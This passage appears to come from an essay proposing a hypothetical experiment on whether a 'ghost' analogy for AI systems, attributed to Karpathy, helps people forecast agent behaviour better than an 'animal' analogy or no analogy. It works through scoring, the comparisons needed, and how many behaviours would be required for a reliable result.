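Even a perfect forecast of 20 per cent would have scored 0.16, because the agent doesn't do the same thing every time. In this invented case, the ghost group does far better than the animal group but no better than the no-analogy group. The ghost analogy would have protected people only from a mistake caused by the animal analogy. That would support Karpathy's warning about animals, but not his claim that a good mental model improves predictions. To support that claim, the ghost group would also have to beat the no-analogy group, and preferably the group with practice.

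The experiment would need many behaviours, however many people took part, because each analogy will happen to suit some of them. Suppose the ghost group's average score is better by 0.02, and this advantage varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 behaviours, the standard error is 0.1/√25, or 0.02, so the advantage could easily be chance. With 100 behaviours, the standard error falls to 0.01, and the advantage is twice the standard error, which is about the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously.

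Karpathy also said that a good mental model would help people predict what these systems will be like in the future. The researchers could test this by inviting the same participants back when the next model is due, without telling them how their first forecasts turned out.
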